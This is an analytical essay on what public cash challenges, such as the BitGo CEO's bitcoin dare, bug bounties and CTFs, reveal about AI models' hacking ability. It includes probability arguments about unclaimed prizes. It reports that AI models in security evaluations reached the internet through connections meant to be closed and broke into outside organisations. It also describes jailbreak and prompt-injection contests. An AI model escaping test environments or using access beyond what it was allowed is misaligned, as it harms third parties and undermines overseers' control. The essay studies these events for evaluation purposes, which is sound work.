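# Public cash challenges as evidence about AI hacking ability

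## What a cash challenge is, and what it is asked to show

A cash challenge is a public offer of money to anyone who breaks a stated target or solves a set of hacking tasks. Software companies and conference organisers have made such offers for decades, mostly to find weak points before criminals do. By 2026 people were also using them to check AI companies' claims about how well their models, the programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, can hack.

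In August 2026, Mike Belshe, head of the bitcoin custody firm BitGo, dared Anthropic, the maker of Claude, to steal about $6 million in bitcoin from one of BitGo's wallets, according to IBTimes UK's *Bitgo CEO Challenges Anthropic To Steal $6M in Bitcoin* (2026). Hacking ability can also be tested in a laboratory. On 1 December, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help or a way in planted by the network's builders. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result shows what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get them to do.

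AISI knew which models it ran, how many times it ran them and how often each one failed (an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time). An onlooker could learn from Belshe's wallet only whether the coins had moved.

### Flaws, attacks and models

A vulnerability is a security flaw, such as a login page that lets in anyone who leaves the password blank. An exploit is a working attack that uses a vulnerability, such as a small program that opens customers' accounts through that page. Many flaws never lead to a usable attack, so skill at finding them and skill at exploiting them should be measured separately. Anthropic's figures for the Firefox browser illustrate the difference. Its model Claude Mythos Preview turned the flaws it found there into 181 usable attacks, while the company's previous flagship produced two (Schneier and Lie, *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, 2026).

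A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has had no chance to fix. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes an example. OpenAI was testing whether its model Astra could write exploits for known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages, and the model found and used two previously unknown flaws.

A chatbot that only answers questions can describe an attack but can't carry one out. An agent is a model that uses tools to act in steps. If asked to check a website, for example, it scans the site, reads the results and chooses what to try next. The harness is the software that supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions. It might let the model run commands and keep a list of failed approaches so that the model doesn't repeat them.

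Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can on a task. When testers do too little of it, low scores reflect their effort more than the model's ability. In one set of measurements, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. AISI had capped the model at 2.5 million tokens (fragments of text) per task and acknowledged that results under this cap understate what leading models can do.

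Uplift is how much better people do with a model than comparable people do without it. If 12 of 20 students break into a practice machine with a model's help, and 5 of 20 similar students do so without it, the uplift is 7 students in 20.

### Four ways of offering the money

Belshe's offer was an open dare, a cash challenge that someone announces without written rules, scope or judging. Such a dare is easy to make, and anyone can understand it. Nobody knows beforehand whether a way in exists, and the person offering the money usually believes there isn't one.

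In a capture-the-flag competition (CTF), the organisers hide strings of text, called flags, inside puzzles or prepared systems. Teams score points by finding them, and any prize money goes to the highest scorers. Because the organisers built a way into each task, they can learn something about the entrants when a task goes unsolved. The tasks are somewhat artificial, though, because they are designed to have a solution of about the right size for a weekend's play, and a company's real network isn't.

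A bug bounty is a company's standing or time-limited offer to pay for reports of security flaws in real products, within a stated scope. The company's staff or a contractor check each report. The finder steals nothing and often doesn't need a finished exploit, because a clear description of the flaw may be enough. A bounty payment is therefore strong evidence that a flaw existed, but weaker evidence that anyone could have done damage with it.

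In a live exploit contest, entrants attack an up-to-date product in front of judges, at a set time, and win only if the attack works. Pwn2Own, which began in 2007, is a well-known example. Contestants bring exploits prepared in advance, get a limited number of attempts within a time limit, and hand over the details so that the maker can fix the product. Few people dispute these wins. But the judges see only the last few minutes of work that may have taken months, and they don't see which tools the contestant used to prepare.

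In all of these formats, payment depends only on the result, unless the rules address the use of tools. A company pays the same bounty for a flaw whether a model found it in an hour or a person found it after a month.

### Hacking with an AI, and hacking an AI

In another type of contest with a very similar name, the AI is the target. Entrants try to jailbreak a model, which means using prompts to get it to break its own rules, or try prompt injection, which means slipping it instructions it should not obey. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides the instructions in something the model will come across while it works, such as a web page or a forum post.

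Public cash challenges can offer substantial prizes. In August 2026, the security firm CrowdStrike and Amazon's cloud division announced a $100,000 virtual game built on attacks against AI agents (Mitchell, *CrowdStrike launches AI security challenge with AWS*, 2026). In October, the security company Gray Swan relaunched its online Arena with $300,000 in prizes for indirect prompt injection against agents, sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI (Kahn, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, 2026). In November, the security firm Cato Networks offered $10,000 to each of the first three people to defeat AgentSense, its tool for stopping agents from following instructions they should distrust, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 (*資安業者懸賞萬美元徵求駭客破解AI防護工具*, 2026).

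A winner in one of these contests has shown skill at misleading a model, or has found a flaw in the product that guards it. Neither shows whether the model could break into a bank, and a model that is easy to mislead may still be very good at hacking. Kahn writes that the top performer on Gray Swan's original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne with a knack for getting models past their guardrails, which is evidence about the guardrails rather than the models' hacking ability.

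Jailbreak contests do relate to AI hacking in one way, because they test the safeguards that help keep a capable model's hacking ability from the public. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These refusal rates measure the safeguards and don't show how well either model can hack.

### Three claims that one headline can blur

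"AI can now hack companies" has at least three meanings, and evidence for one of them may be nearly worthless for another.

AI hacking ability can mean that a model attacks alone. OpenAI's safety framework uses a definition of this sort for its "Critical" level. A model reaches that level if it can, without human intervention, find and exploit zero-days in many well-defended real systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold. Even under this definition, ability is a matter of degree. The testing company Irregular sets models to find zero-days in real software and hardware. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, it reports that Astra had success rates of 63% on the easy challenges and 39% on the hard ones, and solved none in the "Elite" class.

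A model can also act alone without doing anything clever. During security evaluations in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside the test. Martin (2026) notes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. These episodes are therefore good evidence of autonomy but not of exceptional skill.

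The headline can instead mean that a model helps experts. Schneier and Lie make this argument about industrial control systems, medical devices and regional banking software, which differ from the widely used code that models learned from. They expect Mythos Preview to perform worst on these systems when it works alone. But an attacker who already knows the field could use its reasoning as a "force multiplier", so they worry that the model may succeed "for whoever brings the expertise". On this view, a test of the model alone would be falsely reassuring.

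AI hacking ability can also mean that a model lets novices do what they could not do before. The columnist Thomas Friedman warned in the *New York Times* that if Mythos became widely available, the power to hack major infrastructure would pass to "every criminal actor, terrorist organization and country, no matter how small". Newport quotes this passage to dispute it in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?* (2026). The direct test of Friedman's claim is an uplift study with untrained people.

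The first claim doesn't establish the third. Even if a model needs no help, a beginner has to get hold of it with its safeguards off, and has to know what to aim it at and what to do once inside. Cost would be little obstacle. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's fastest run against AISI's network used an estimated $50 of computing.

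It is seldom clear from a payout alone which of the claims it supports. If a veteran hacker wins a live contest with an agent's help, the win bears on the claim about experts. If an anonymous person empties a wallet, the theft might bear on any of the claims, or on none if the thief didn't use a model.

### Why people turned to dares in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but declined to release it publicly. The company said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to about 50 organisations, including Microsoft and Apple, so that they could fix vulnerabilities first. OpenAI soon announced its own restricted cyber model.

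Outsiders thus had a startling claim that they could not check. Schneier and Lie thought that Anthropic was trying to act responsibly, but complained that the public had seen only a "highlight reel". They most wanted to know the rate of false alarms, because if a model reports thousands of imaginary flaws along with the real ones, skilled people still have to sort them. Newport went further and called the model solid incremental progress. Mythos had scored 83.1% on a well-known security benchmark where Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, and Anthropic had already credited Opus 4.6 with finding more than 500 zero-days. George Hotz, a programmer known for early hacks of the iPhone and the PlayStation 3, also called the laboratories' claims exaggerated.

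Some of the sceptics' evidence was weaker than it sounded. The most quoted was a report by the security company Aisle that eight small, cheap models could all spot a FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had showcased. A reader commenting on Newport's essay quoted Aisle's own caveats to point out that the company had given its models the faulty code directly, often with a hint. Most of the work in finding a flaw is locating the right piece of code among millions of lines. When the code-scanning firm Semgrep gave publicly available models the right files and no hint, none found the flaw.

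Software maintainers reported mixed results. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool cURL, found one minor vulnerability with a Mythos scan and dismissed the model as a marketing stunt, though cURL is among the most heavily inspected programs. Firefox's developers fixed 423 security flaws that April and credited Mythos with finding 271 of them.

Someone who cannot run an AI model can still test claims about its hacking ability by naming a target, putting up money and waiting to see whether the model can break in. Belshe made his offer after Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations. InternetUA's *Найпотужнішому штучному інтелекту запропонували зламати біткоїн-гаманець* (2026) paraphrases him as saying that the company was either bad at building isolated test environments or very good at advertising them, or possibly both. It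 also describes public tests of this kind as an increasingly popular way to check technology companies' promises.

Restricted access to AI models made cash challenges attractive but also less useful as evidence. The disputed claim was about models that the laboratories were holding back, but entrants would have to use whatever models they could get, with whatever safeguards those models had.

Independent testing has since undercut the broader charge that the laboratories were inflating what their models could do, though one can still argue about how big a leap Mythos Preview was. AISI had already found in April that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an earlier cyber range, a simulated network for practising or testing attacks. That range imitated a small, weakly defended company, and the December range had much stronger security. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on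 Its Own?* (2026) lists fair reservations about the December range: no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre nonetheless titled its response *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

Friedman's fear is harder to judge. In late September Martin reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates and that no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. Two months later, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the National Cyber Security Centre had found an increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributed the increase to freely available hacking frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access. It added that the attacks exploited no new weaknesses and that the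 tools gave the typical attacker no new capabilities, but made attacks faster, larger in scale, more persistent and less costly.

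## What follows from a prize that is won or left unclaimed

People were arguing about what an unclaimed prize shows long before anyone could enter a contest with an AI model. In the 1990s companies liked to offer large sums to whoever could break their firewall or cipher, and their reasoning was that if nobody collected, the product must be secure. Schneier (1998), in *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests*, called this a terrible way to demonstrate security. (This is Bruce Schneier, the cryptographer who much later wrote the Mythos essay with David Lie.)

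When nobody claimed the prize in older challenges, the sponsors concluded that their product was strong. If nobody claims the prize in a dare like Belshe's, an onlooker in 2026 may conclude instead that the AI is weak. Both conclusions depend on somebody competent having tried.

### Schneier's objections

Schneier thought most contests had unfair terms. People who study how to break ciphers normally assume that an attacker knows everything about the system except the secret key, and they count partial results, such as a proof that a cipher is weaker than advertised. Contest sponsors often kept the design hidden and recognised only one kind of win. In the mid-1980s, for example, the designers of a cipher called FEAL published an encrypted file and offered a prize to the first person who could read it. Nobody won the prize, although cryptographers have since broken FEAL many times and agree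 that it was badly flawed.

He also complained that nobody controls the analysis. If ten people each spend 100 hours on a contest, the sponsor can't claim 1,000 hours of scrutiny, because they may all have tried the same things and some may be beginners.

Schneier's last objection was about money. At $125 an hour, which he considered a conservative rate for a competent codebreaker, a $10,000 prize pays for 80 hours, or two weeks' work, which is too little even to dig through the code. He thought that $100,000 might be worth a look and that $1 million "starts to become interesting", but few companies could afford that much. This calculation overstates the incentive because it assumes the expert will win. An expert with a one-in-ten chance of winning should value the $10,000 prize at $1,000, or one day's work.

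Schneier imagined offering $10,000 to the first person to break into his home and steal a book. If no one takes the book, that doesn't prove the house is secure. Perhaps no burglar heard about the offer, or the good ones were busy. Perhaps one got in but decided to come back when the house held something worth more than $10,000.

Schneier did allow exceptions. He thought the security company RSA's contests in factoring large numbers, the problem its cipher relies on, were fair and useful because researchers wanted to work on factoring anyway. Later, in *Bug Bounties Are Not Security* (2005), he described bug bounties as a reasonable addition to a security programme, though no substitute for hired testers.

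Google's records suggest that he was too pessimistic about money, at least where the sponsor is well known and reliably pays. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) studied what happened after July 2024, when Google raised its top reward for flaws in its most sensitive services from $31,337 to $101,010. Reports that reviewers marked as exceptional rose from 1.5 a month to 4.67. The number of newcomers hardly changed, but they included a small group of very productive people, and veterans turned to more valuable flaws. Google's programmes with unchanged rewards showed no similar rise, though Wang and colleagues caution that outside events could have contributed. They ended the main study period in 2024 partly to keep AI tools from affecting the results, so their figures describe how people responded to money before those tools spread.

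### What cheap AI attempts change

Schneier's calculation is based on contestants using expert time for every hour of the work, which they don't have to do if they use an agent. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on AISI's network cost $50 in computing. That would pay for 24 minutes of work by Schneier's codebreaker, and a $10,000 prize would cover 200 such runs.

A person still has to set up the agent, choose its target and sort real findings from false ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this takes an expert eight hours at $125 an hour and that the contestant pays for 20 runs at $50 each. The entry costs $2,000, so with a $10,000 prize it is worth making if the chance of winning is better than one in five. Two weeks of work by hand would cost $10,000 at the same hourly rate, so the contestant would break even only if the win were certain.

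Bowley, in *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?*, argued from AISI's first results for Mythos Preview that a human expert would do the same job more cheaply, faster and more reliably. After the $50 run, that argument no longer holds for simulated networks, but heavily defended products are different. Vlcek, in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, observes that asking a leading model to find a flaw costs pennies, yet brokers pay up to $9 million for an attack that takes over a modern smartphone without its owner touching anything. Vlcek was writing for Aisle, which sells AI bug-finding and so has an interest in discovery staying valuable. Still, we would expect prices like these if attempts had become cheap while successes against the hardest targets stayed rare.

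The cost of an attempt also affects how many people try. *Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan, 2023) analyses a contest in which each person weighs the cost of searching against the expected winnings before deciding whether to search. Every extra rival reduces those winnings, so people drop out. Even an unlimited crowd may therefore miss a flaw, and inviting more people can lower the chance that anyone finds it. The crowd is guaranteed to find the flaw only if some people can search at no cost to themselves.

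A follow-up paper, *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske, 2024), gives the chance that somebody in a very large crowd finds an existing flaw as 1 − e^(−qκ), where q is each searcher's chance of finding it and κ is the expected number of searchers. The value of κ depends on the prize, the lowest cost at which anyone can search, and how likely people think it is that a flaw exists.

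In another invented example, the prize is $10,000 and each searcher has a 10% chance of finding a flaw that everyone knows exists. If the cheapest search costs $500, about 16 people search, and the chance that someone finds the flaw is about 80%. At $50 a search, about 200 people search and success is nearly certain. At $2,000 nobody enters, because even a searcher with no rivals could expect only $1,000. Doubt about whether a flaw exists also discourages searching. If people think a flaw is only 50% likely, a $500 search can at best break even, which is a real disadvantage for an open challenge whose sponsor insists that the target is unbreakable.

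Cheap attempts therefore largely answer Schneier's objection about money, but they don't address unfair terms. They may make the problem of uncontrolled analysis worse, because the model of the crowd assumes that each search succeeds or fails independently, and 200 people using the same AI model aren't searching independently.

### Making a prize measure something

Lie and Satyanarayanan gave the most direct reply to Schneier in their 2007 paper, *Quantifying the Strength of Security Systems*. They accepted his criticisms of past contests but blamed the way companies had run them, and proposed that an independent body run them instead. A company would submit its product along with three terms: the attacker's goal and constraints, the length of the challenge, and the reward. The body's own experts would audit the product first, and the public could attack it only if they found no flaw. If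 nobody won, the body would issue a certificate stating the three terms and an expiry date.

The company would pay the organisation overseeing the challenge a fee smaller than the reward, so the organisation would lose money whenever it let a weak product through. Lie and Satyanarayanan compare this to insurance. The arrangement addresses the problem of arbitrary rules, because one organisation oversees similar challenges for similar products. It also ensures that competent people have examined the product at least once.

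An unclaimed prize can at best rank products by security. If two similar products survive similar challenges, the one with the larger reward and longer period is presumably stronger, but Lie and Satyanarayanan admit that nobody knows by how much. They doubt that a product that survives for ten months is ten times as secure as one that survives for one month. They also expected certificates to last a few years, which now looks far too long. According to CyberScoop, no language model could complete an expert-level CTF task in AISI's tests before April 2025, and Mythos Preview later completed 73% of them. A certificate from early 2025 would be weak evidence that a product could withstand attackers a year later.

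Stuart Schechter's *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (2002) defines the "cost to break" as the lowest expected cost at which anyone could discover and exploit a flaw in a system. Rewards can set both an upper and a lower limit on this cost. If somebody sells a working exploit for a $5,000 reward, a criminal could presumably have bought it for the same price, so the cost to break is no more than $5,000. The lower limit takes longer to establish, because a company must offer $5,000 for every new flaw, fix each one and wait until the reports stop. Anyone able to supply another flaw for less than $5,000 would have done so, so the cost to break is at least that much. Schechter's thesis calls this measure the market price of vulnerability, and a 2006 Financial Cryptography blog post, *The Market Price of a Vulnerability*, uses the same name.

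A paid reward sets a firmer limit than an unclaimed one, because somebody did hand over an exploit at that price. An unclaimed reward sets a limit only if the people able to break the system know about the offer, expect the sponsor to pay and have no better use for the flaw. *Bug Auctions* (Ozment, 2004) points out that the unclaimed sum only approximates the cost to break, because it also includes factors such as the tester's risk and the trouble of making a claim. The sponsor also doesn't know how many testers are active. If the reward rises over time, testers may agree to hold back their findings until it is higher.

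The offer also has to stay open long enough for someone to do the work. According to The Stack's *Vercel puts $1m on the table for hackers to escape its sandbox*, the cloud company Vercel ran a two-week contest that paid up to $50,000 for each flaw in its sandbox, an isolated space for running untrusted code. Its chief executive hoped to bring transparency to "what frontier models can and cannot do" against real guardrails. At Schneier's rate, $50,000 pays for 400 hours, or ten weeks of one expert's time, so an expert working alone would run out of time long before the money stopped covering the work. If the prize had gone unclaimed, that would have been evidence that a quick break costs more than the prize, but much weaker evidence about a slow one.

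Schechter's measure is awkward for judging AI because it depends on the target and the cheapest available attacker, whatever tools that attacker uses. A reward that stays open and unclaimed suggests that publicly available models haven't made the break cheap, but a model still inside a laboratory could do so.

### From a capable model to a public win

Schneier's objections can be turned into arithmetic. Suppose that a capable model exists, meaning one that entrants can obtain and that, properly used, has a good chance of breaking the target. The public will hear of a win only if four things happen in turn:

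P(public win | capable model) = P(serious attempt) × P(strong model and setup used) × P(success within the rules) × P(success claimed)

P is probability, and the vertical bar means "given". Each factor after the first is also conditional on the step before it, so the last factor is the chance that someone who succeeded within the rules says so. Multiplying the factors without that condition would give the wrong answer, because people who make a serious attempt are much more likely than casual visitors to have a good harness.

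A serious attempt requires someone to hear of the offer, find it worthwhile and put in real effort, so Schneier's figure of $125 an hour applies to this factor. The next factor is elicitation, because an entrant may use an old model or a poor harness, or run into the model's safeguards. Success within the rules depends on how hard the target is and what the sponsor forbids. FEAL's contestants failed at this step because the sponsor accepted only the contents of one file. The burglar who looks around and leaves has completed every step except the last.

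The table shows the chain for a loose dare with little prize money and no written rules, and for a tight challenge with clear terms, good access and a trusted judge. All the numbers are invented to illustrate how the steps combine, and none are estimates for a real contest.

| Step, given the one before | Loose dare | Tight challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody makes a serious attempt | 0.30 | 0.95 |
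| They use a strong model and setup | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| They succeed within the rules | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| They claim the success | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Chance of a public win | 0.042 | 0.49 |

None of the loose dare's factors looks very low on its own, but multiplied together they give about a 4% chance that the public would hear of a win, even though a capable model exists.

### When nobody wins

The more surprising an unclaimed prize would be if a capable model existed, the more it should lower a reader's belief that one does. This example assumes for now that nobody could win without a capable model, and that the reader starts with a 50% belief that one exists. Of 1,000 loose dares, 500 would then be in worlds with a capable model, producing 21 wins and 479 unclaimed prizes. The 500 in worlds without one would all produce unclaimed prizes. A capable model therefore exists in 479 of the 979 cases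 with an unclaimed prize, or 49%, so an unclaimed prize lowers the reader's belief by about one percentage point.

An unclaimed prize is much more informative in the tight challenge. About 244 of the 500 cases with a capable model end in a win, which leaves 256 unclaimed prizes alongside the 500 from the other group. If the prize goes unclaimed, the probability that the model is capable falls to 256 in 756, or about 34%. This is meaningful evidence against the capability, but far from a refutation.

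It would take 16 unclaimed loose dares to provide as much evidence as one unclaimed tight challenge, and only if the dares went unclaimed independently of one another. They probably wouldn't, because skilled people who ignore one badly paid dare are likely to ignore the next for the same reason.

The effect of an unclaimed prize also depends on the reader's starting belief. A reader who has seen AISI's results might begin at 90% for a claim about breaking into company networks. An unclaimed tight challenge on a similar network would lower that to about 82%, while an unclaimed loose dare would barely change it. Anyone who concludes from an untouched wallet that the laboratories' claims are hype must either have heavily doubted those claims beforehand or be treating the dare as a much tighter test than it was.

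Rough guesses are good enough for the loose dare. Doubling the chance of a serious attempt from 0.3 to 0.6 still leaves the belief at about 48%. The tight challenge is more sensitive to the chance of success within the rules. If that chance were 0.3 instead of 0.6, the belief would fall only to 43%. The chance of success depends partly on what "capable" means. A model that breaks such targets once in 50 runs and one that does so nearly every time could both be called capable, but an unclaimed prize is much stronger evidence against the second.

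### When somebody wins

People were breaking into systems before AI could help, so a win doesn't prove that a capable model exists. Suppose that in the tight challenge people would win without AI 30% of the time, independently of whether the AI route succeeds. If a capable model exists, the prize goes unclaimed only when both routes fail, with probability 0.51 × 0.70, or about 0.36. The chance of a win is then 64%, compared with 30% if there is no capable model.

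Of 1,000 tight challenges, about 321 of the 500 with a capable model now end in a win, as do 150 of the 500 without one. A reader who learns that somebody won, but not how, should raise the probability that there was a capable model from 50% to 321 in 471, or about 68%. In the loose dare, the same information would raise it only to about 52%, because nearly all the wins would come from people working without AI.

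An unclaimed prize in the tight challenge still lowers the belief to about 34%, because human winners claim 30% of the otherwise unclaimed prizes in both groups. This assumes that human wins are independent of whether the AI route would work. But the entrants who could win by hand may also be the ones who would get the most out of a model. If every human win came where the AI route would also have worked, an unattributed win would move the belief only to 62%, and an unclaimed prize would lower it only to 42%.

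When a win is unattributed, the human success rate matters most. If people working without AI would win a loose dare only 2% of the time, a win would raise the belief to about 75%. So a loose dare can be quite informative once somebody wins it, even if the reader learned almost nothing while it went unclaimed, as long as people rarely break the target.

If the winner publishes complete records and nobody doubts that the model did the work, the reader can be almost sure that a model can break this target, because it has done so once. The win doesn't show how often the model succeeds, how much its failed attempts cost, or whether it could break the next target.

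Contests publicize wins but rarely report how many entrants failed. If 200 entrants each independently ran a model with a 1% chance of success, there would be an 87% chance that at least one of them won. The headline would be the same for a model that succeeded nearly every time, although that model would be far more useful to a criminal. A success rate, such as the 73% that CyberScoop reported for Mythos Preview, would distinguish the two models.

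### Why many entrants may count as one

A sponsor whose prize goes unclaimed will naturally cite the number of people who tried. Schneier's question about the ten analysts is even more relevant here, because entrants who use the same model share its knowledge and blind spots.

Suppose 20 serious entrants each have a 20% chance of winning if a capable model exists, and again that nobody can win without one. If their attempts are independent, a capable model would produce at least one winner 98.8% of the time, so an unclaimed prize would cut a 50% belief in the capability to about 1%. But if the 20% is instead the chance that the target has a weakness the model can exploit, all the entrants would succeed or fail together. The other 19 entrants would then add no evidence, and an unclaimed prize would lower the belief only to 44%.

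Real contests fall somewhere between these extremes. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 public bug bounty programmes and found that each researcher could expect to discover only a limited number of flaws in any one of them. The programmes needed large crowds, which fits an older theory that testers find different flaws because their skills and habits differ. A crowd that relies on the same AI model has less of this variety. Ozment noted that human testers may likewise find the same flaws first if they share rules of thumb about where to look.

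Entrants can restore some variety by using different models, harnesses and hunches. More runs of the same model help when it failed through bad luck, such as by spending its time on an unpromising part of the system, but they help very little when the attack needs an idea the model doesn't have. Similarly, if ten entrants use one model to find the same flaw, they have shown that the result is repeatable on that target, but they haven't given ten independent demonstrations that the model can break other targets.

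## How the target and the rules decide what a result means

Belshe posted his dare on X. The wallet held 100 bitcoin, then worth about $6.3 million, according to NDTV's *'Steal 100 Bitcoin'*, and the coins were still there on 4 August 2026. InternetUA reported the day before that Anthropic had not responded publicly. No theft seems to have followed, and Belshe doesn't seem to have published any rules. *BitGo CEO Mike Belshe Rejects Claim That AI Can Break Bitcoin* (Singh, 2026) reports that in October he still dismissed the idea that AI would break bitcoin's cryptography, though he agreed that wallets needed protection against future quantum computers.

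Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the disclosure that provoked the dare, came out on 30 July and covered 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models reached the internet through a connection that should have been closed and entered the systems of three organisations. The systems were weakly protected, and the models did not find or exploit any complex vulnerability.

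IBTimes UK summarises Belshe's position as a demand to test AI hacking claims against institutional bitcoin custody, the business of guarding large clients' coins, rather than flawed test environments. But custody tests a different skill from the one shown in one of the incidents, where the model scanned roughly 9,000 systems before it got into one and could use any that was poorly protected. Suppose, for illustration, that one system in a thousand is that badly protected. A model that scans 9,000 will almost certainly find at least one. A model pointed at a single system picked at random has a 0.1% chance, and Belshe didn't pick his at random. A model could therefore endanger thousands of small companies even if it had no chance of breaking into his wallet.

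### What two keys out of three protect

Anyone can look up a bitcoin address and see how much it holds. Moving the coins requires a private key, a very large secret number used to create the digital signature on a payment. BitGo's standard wallets use 2-of-3 signing, which means that each wallet has three keys and a payment needs signatures from two of them. The owner can still spend the coins after losing one key, and a thief needs more than one key to steal them.

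Suppose a thief has a 10% chance of getting any given key. If a wallet has one key, the chance of losing the coins is also 10%. With 2-of-3 signing it falls to 2.8%, provided the company keeps the keys separate enough that stealing one makes it no easier to steal another. If all three are in one building under one administrator, the chance may be close to 10% again. Most of the benefit therefore depends on how people look after the keys, which outsiders can't see.

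The wallet might have stayed full because the cryptography held, because BitGo's staff did their jobs well, or because nobody seriously tried.

The cryptography was the least likely part to fail. Each private key has a matching public key, which other people use to check signatures. The best published method for working out the private key from the public one on an ordinary computer takes about 2^128 steps, or about 10^19 years at a trillion steps a second. An AI agent also runs on ordinary computers, so it would need new mathematics to find the key this way.

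If a model found such mathematics, BitGo's 100 coins would be an odd place to look for the evidence. Project Eleven, a company that works on quantum threats to cryptocurrency, counts roughly 6.9 million bitcoin in wallets whose public keys anyone can read. Even at the low prices of early December 2026, those coins were worth about $350 billion, and anyone who broke the cryptography could already take them. The 100 coins in Belshe's wallet would have increased that reward by about one part in 69,000.

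Thieves usually steal bitcoin without breaking its cryptography. On 29 July, shortly before the dare, thieves emptied bitcoin wallets whose keys came from Coinkite's Coldcard device. Bitcoin Optech (2026) traced the thefts to a bug that made the device generate keys with too little randomness, so the keys were much easier to guess. Bitcoin's signatures still worked as designed. Fortune (2026) put the losses at $116 million.

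Requiring several signatures doesn't rule out this sort of loss. In February 2025 thieves took $1.5 billion from an offline multi-signature wallet belonging to the exchange Bybit. Investigators found no obvious vulnerabilities in the wallet's code, according to Schneier on Security's *North Korean Hackers Steal $1.5B in Cryptocurrency* (2025). While Bybit's staff were making a routine transfer, the attackers got the keyholders to approve a transfer that wasn't what it appeared to be. Belshe had no reason to move the coins in his wallet, so a thief would have had no routine transfer to exploit. An idle wallet is probably safer than one that a client uses every week.

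It is also quite possible that nobody competent tried. Belshe named only one company, Anthropic, which had stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. Anthropic had just told the public that its models had broken into three organisations, so it had little to gain by attacking another.

Some evidence suggests that people watch the bitcoin ledger for easy money. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Bots Raced for Test Funds Seconds After Keys Were Exposed* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers put small sums into deliberately vulnerable addresses and disclosed the private keys. Automated programs were competing for the coins within seconds, although the experiment did not establish that any coins changed hands. The experiment resembles a positive control, in which testers plant a flaw they know can be found to check whether their test could detect success. But the programs were using disclosed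 keys, so their speed is not evidence that a skilled person spent a month trying to hack BitGo.

### What Belshe left open

Vercel gave entrants a written scope for its sandbox contest, while Belshe specified only a sum, a wallet and a company.

Nobody outside BitGo could say who was allowed to try. If only Anthropic was eligible, an untouched wallet mainly reflects that company's decision not to take part, but if anyone could enter, it reflects the efforts of an unknown number of people of unknown skill.

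The choice of model matters as much. Belshe named Claude, but Claude comes in several versions. The models in Anthropic's incidents ran without the safeguards on its public products, and Anthropic writes that those safeguards would have blocked what the models did. An outsider who used the public version against BitGo would therefore be testing the safeguards at least as much as the hacking ability. BitGo had reason to know this, because according to Unhashed Newsletter, it backed an open letter in the same month which argued that public safety filters can obstruct legitimate security research and asked AI companies to give vetted bitcoin researchers trusted access to their strongest models.

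The most serious gap is that the challenge doesn't say what an entrant may attack. Cryptometer's *BitGo CEO Stakes 100 BTC in Public Challenge* points out that most cryptocurrency thefts come from compromised credentials, phishing or operational failures. If Belshe meant to allow all of these routes, he was making targets of BitGo's employees and suppliers, who may not have agreed to it. If he meant to exclude them, very little is left to attack except the cryptography, and almost anyone in the field could have predicted the result. A careful entrant would have to assume the narrow reading, and it is also unclear whether a post on X gives anyone legal permission. A criminal could ignore these limits and use any route, so the missing scope makes the test nearly impossible only for honest entrants.

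Belshe set no closing date either. On 4 August, only days into the challenge, NDTV treated the untouched coins as the interesting part of the story, though even a capable team might still have been reading about BitGo's systems. An offer with no deadline can't formally fail, so its sponsor can point to the full wallet after a week or after a year. The prize also rises and falls with the price of bitcoin. At its 3 December low, the 100 coins were worth about $5.1 million.

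It was also unclear who would keep the money. If Anthropic had taken the coins, it might have had to return them and would have gained only publicity, while an anonymous thief could have tried to keep them all. That rewarded the entrant least likely to explain how the attack worked or whether a model was involved.

If the coins had disappeared on 5 August, newspapers would surely have reported that AI had beaten bitcoin custody. But an employee with access to two keys could have taken the coins and left the same entry on the ledger.

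### How sponsors pick their strongest part

Belshe chose what his company is best at protecting, as sponsors have long done. Errata Security's *Snakeoil vs. bounties* (2013) criticizes a cloud company that had offered $25,000 to anyone who could break into its service. The company boasted that 700 hackers from 49 countries had taken up the challenge. But the target was a separate network built for the contest, so entrants couldn't touch the service its customers used. Real attackers look for the weakest part of a system, which the rules had excluded.

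Errata Security contrasts such prizes with bug bounties, which open a whole product to inspection and so force its maker to pay out regularly. It calls Google's Chrome the most trusted browser because it had paid out the most. That goes a little too far, since a company may pay many bounties because its product is huge or its programmers are careless, and a small, well-made product may have few flaws to pay for. Errata Security is still right about scope, because a sponsor who decides exactly where people may look partly determines the result.

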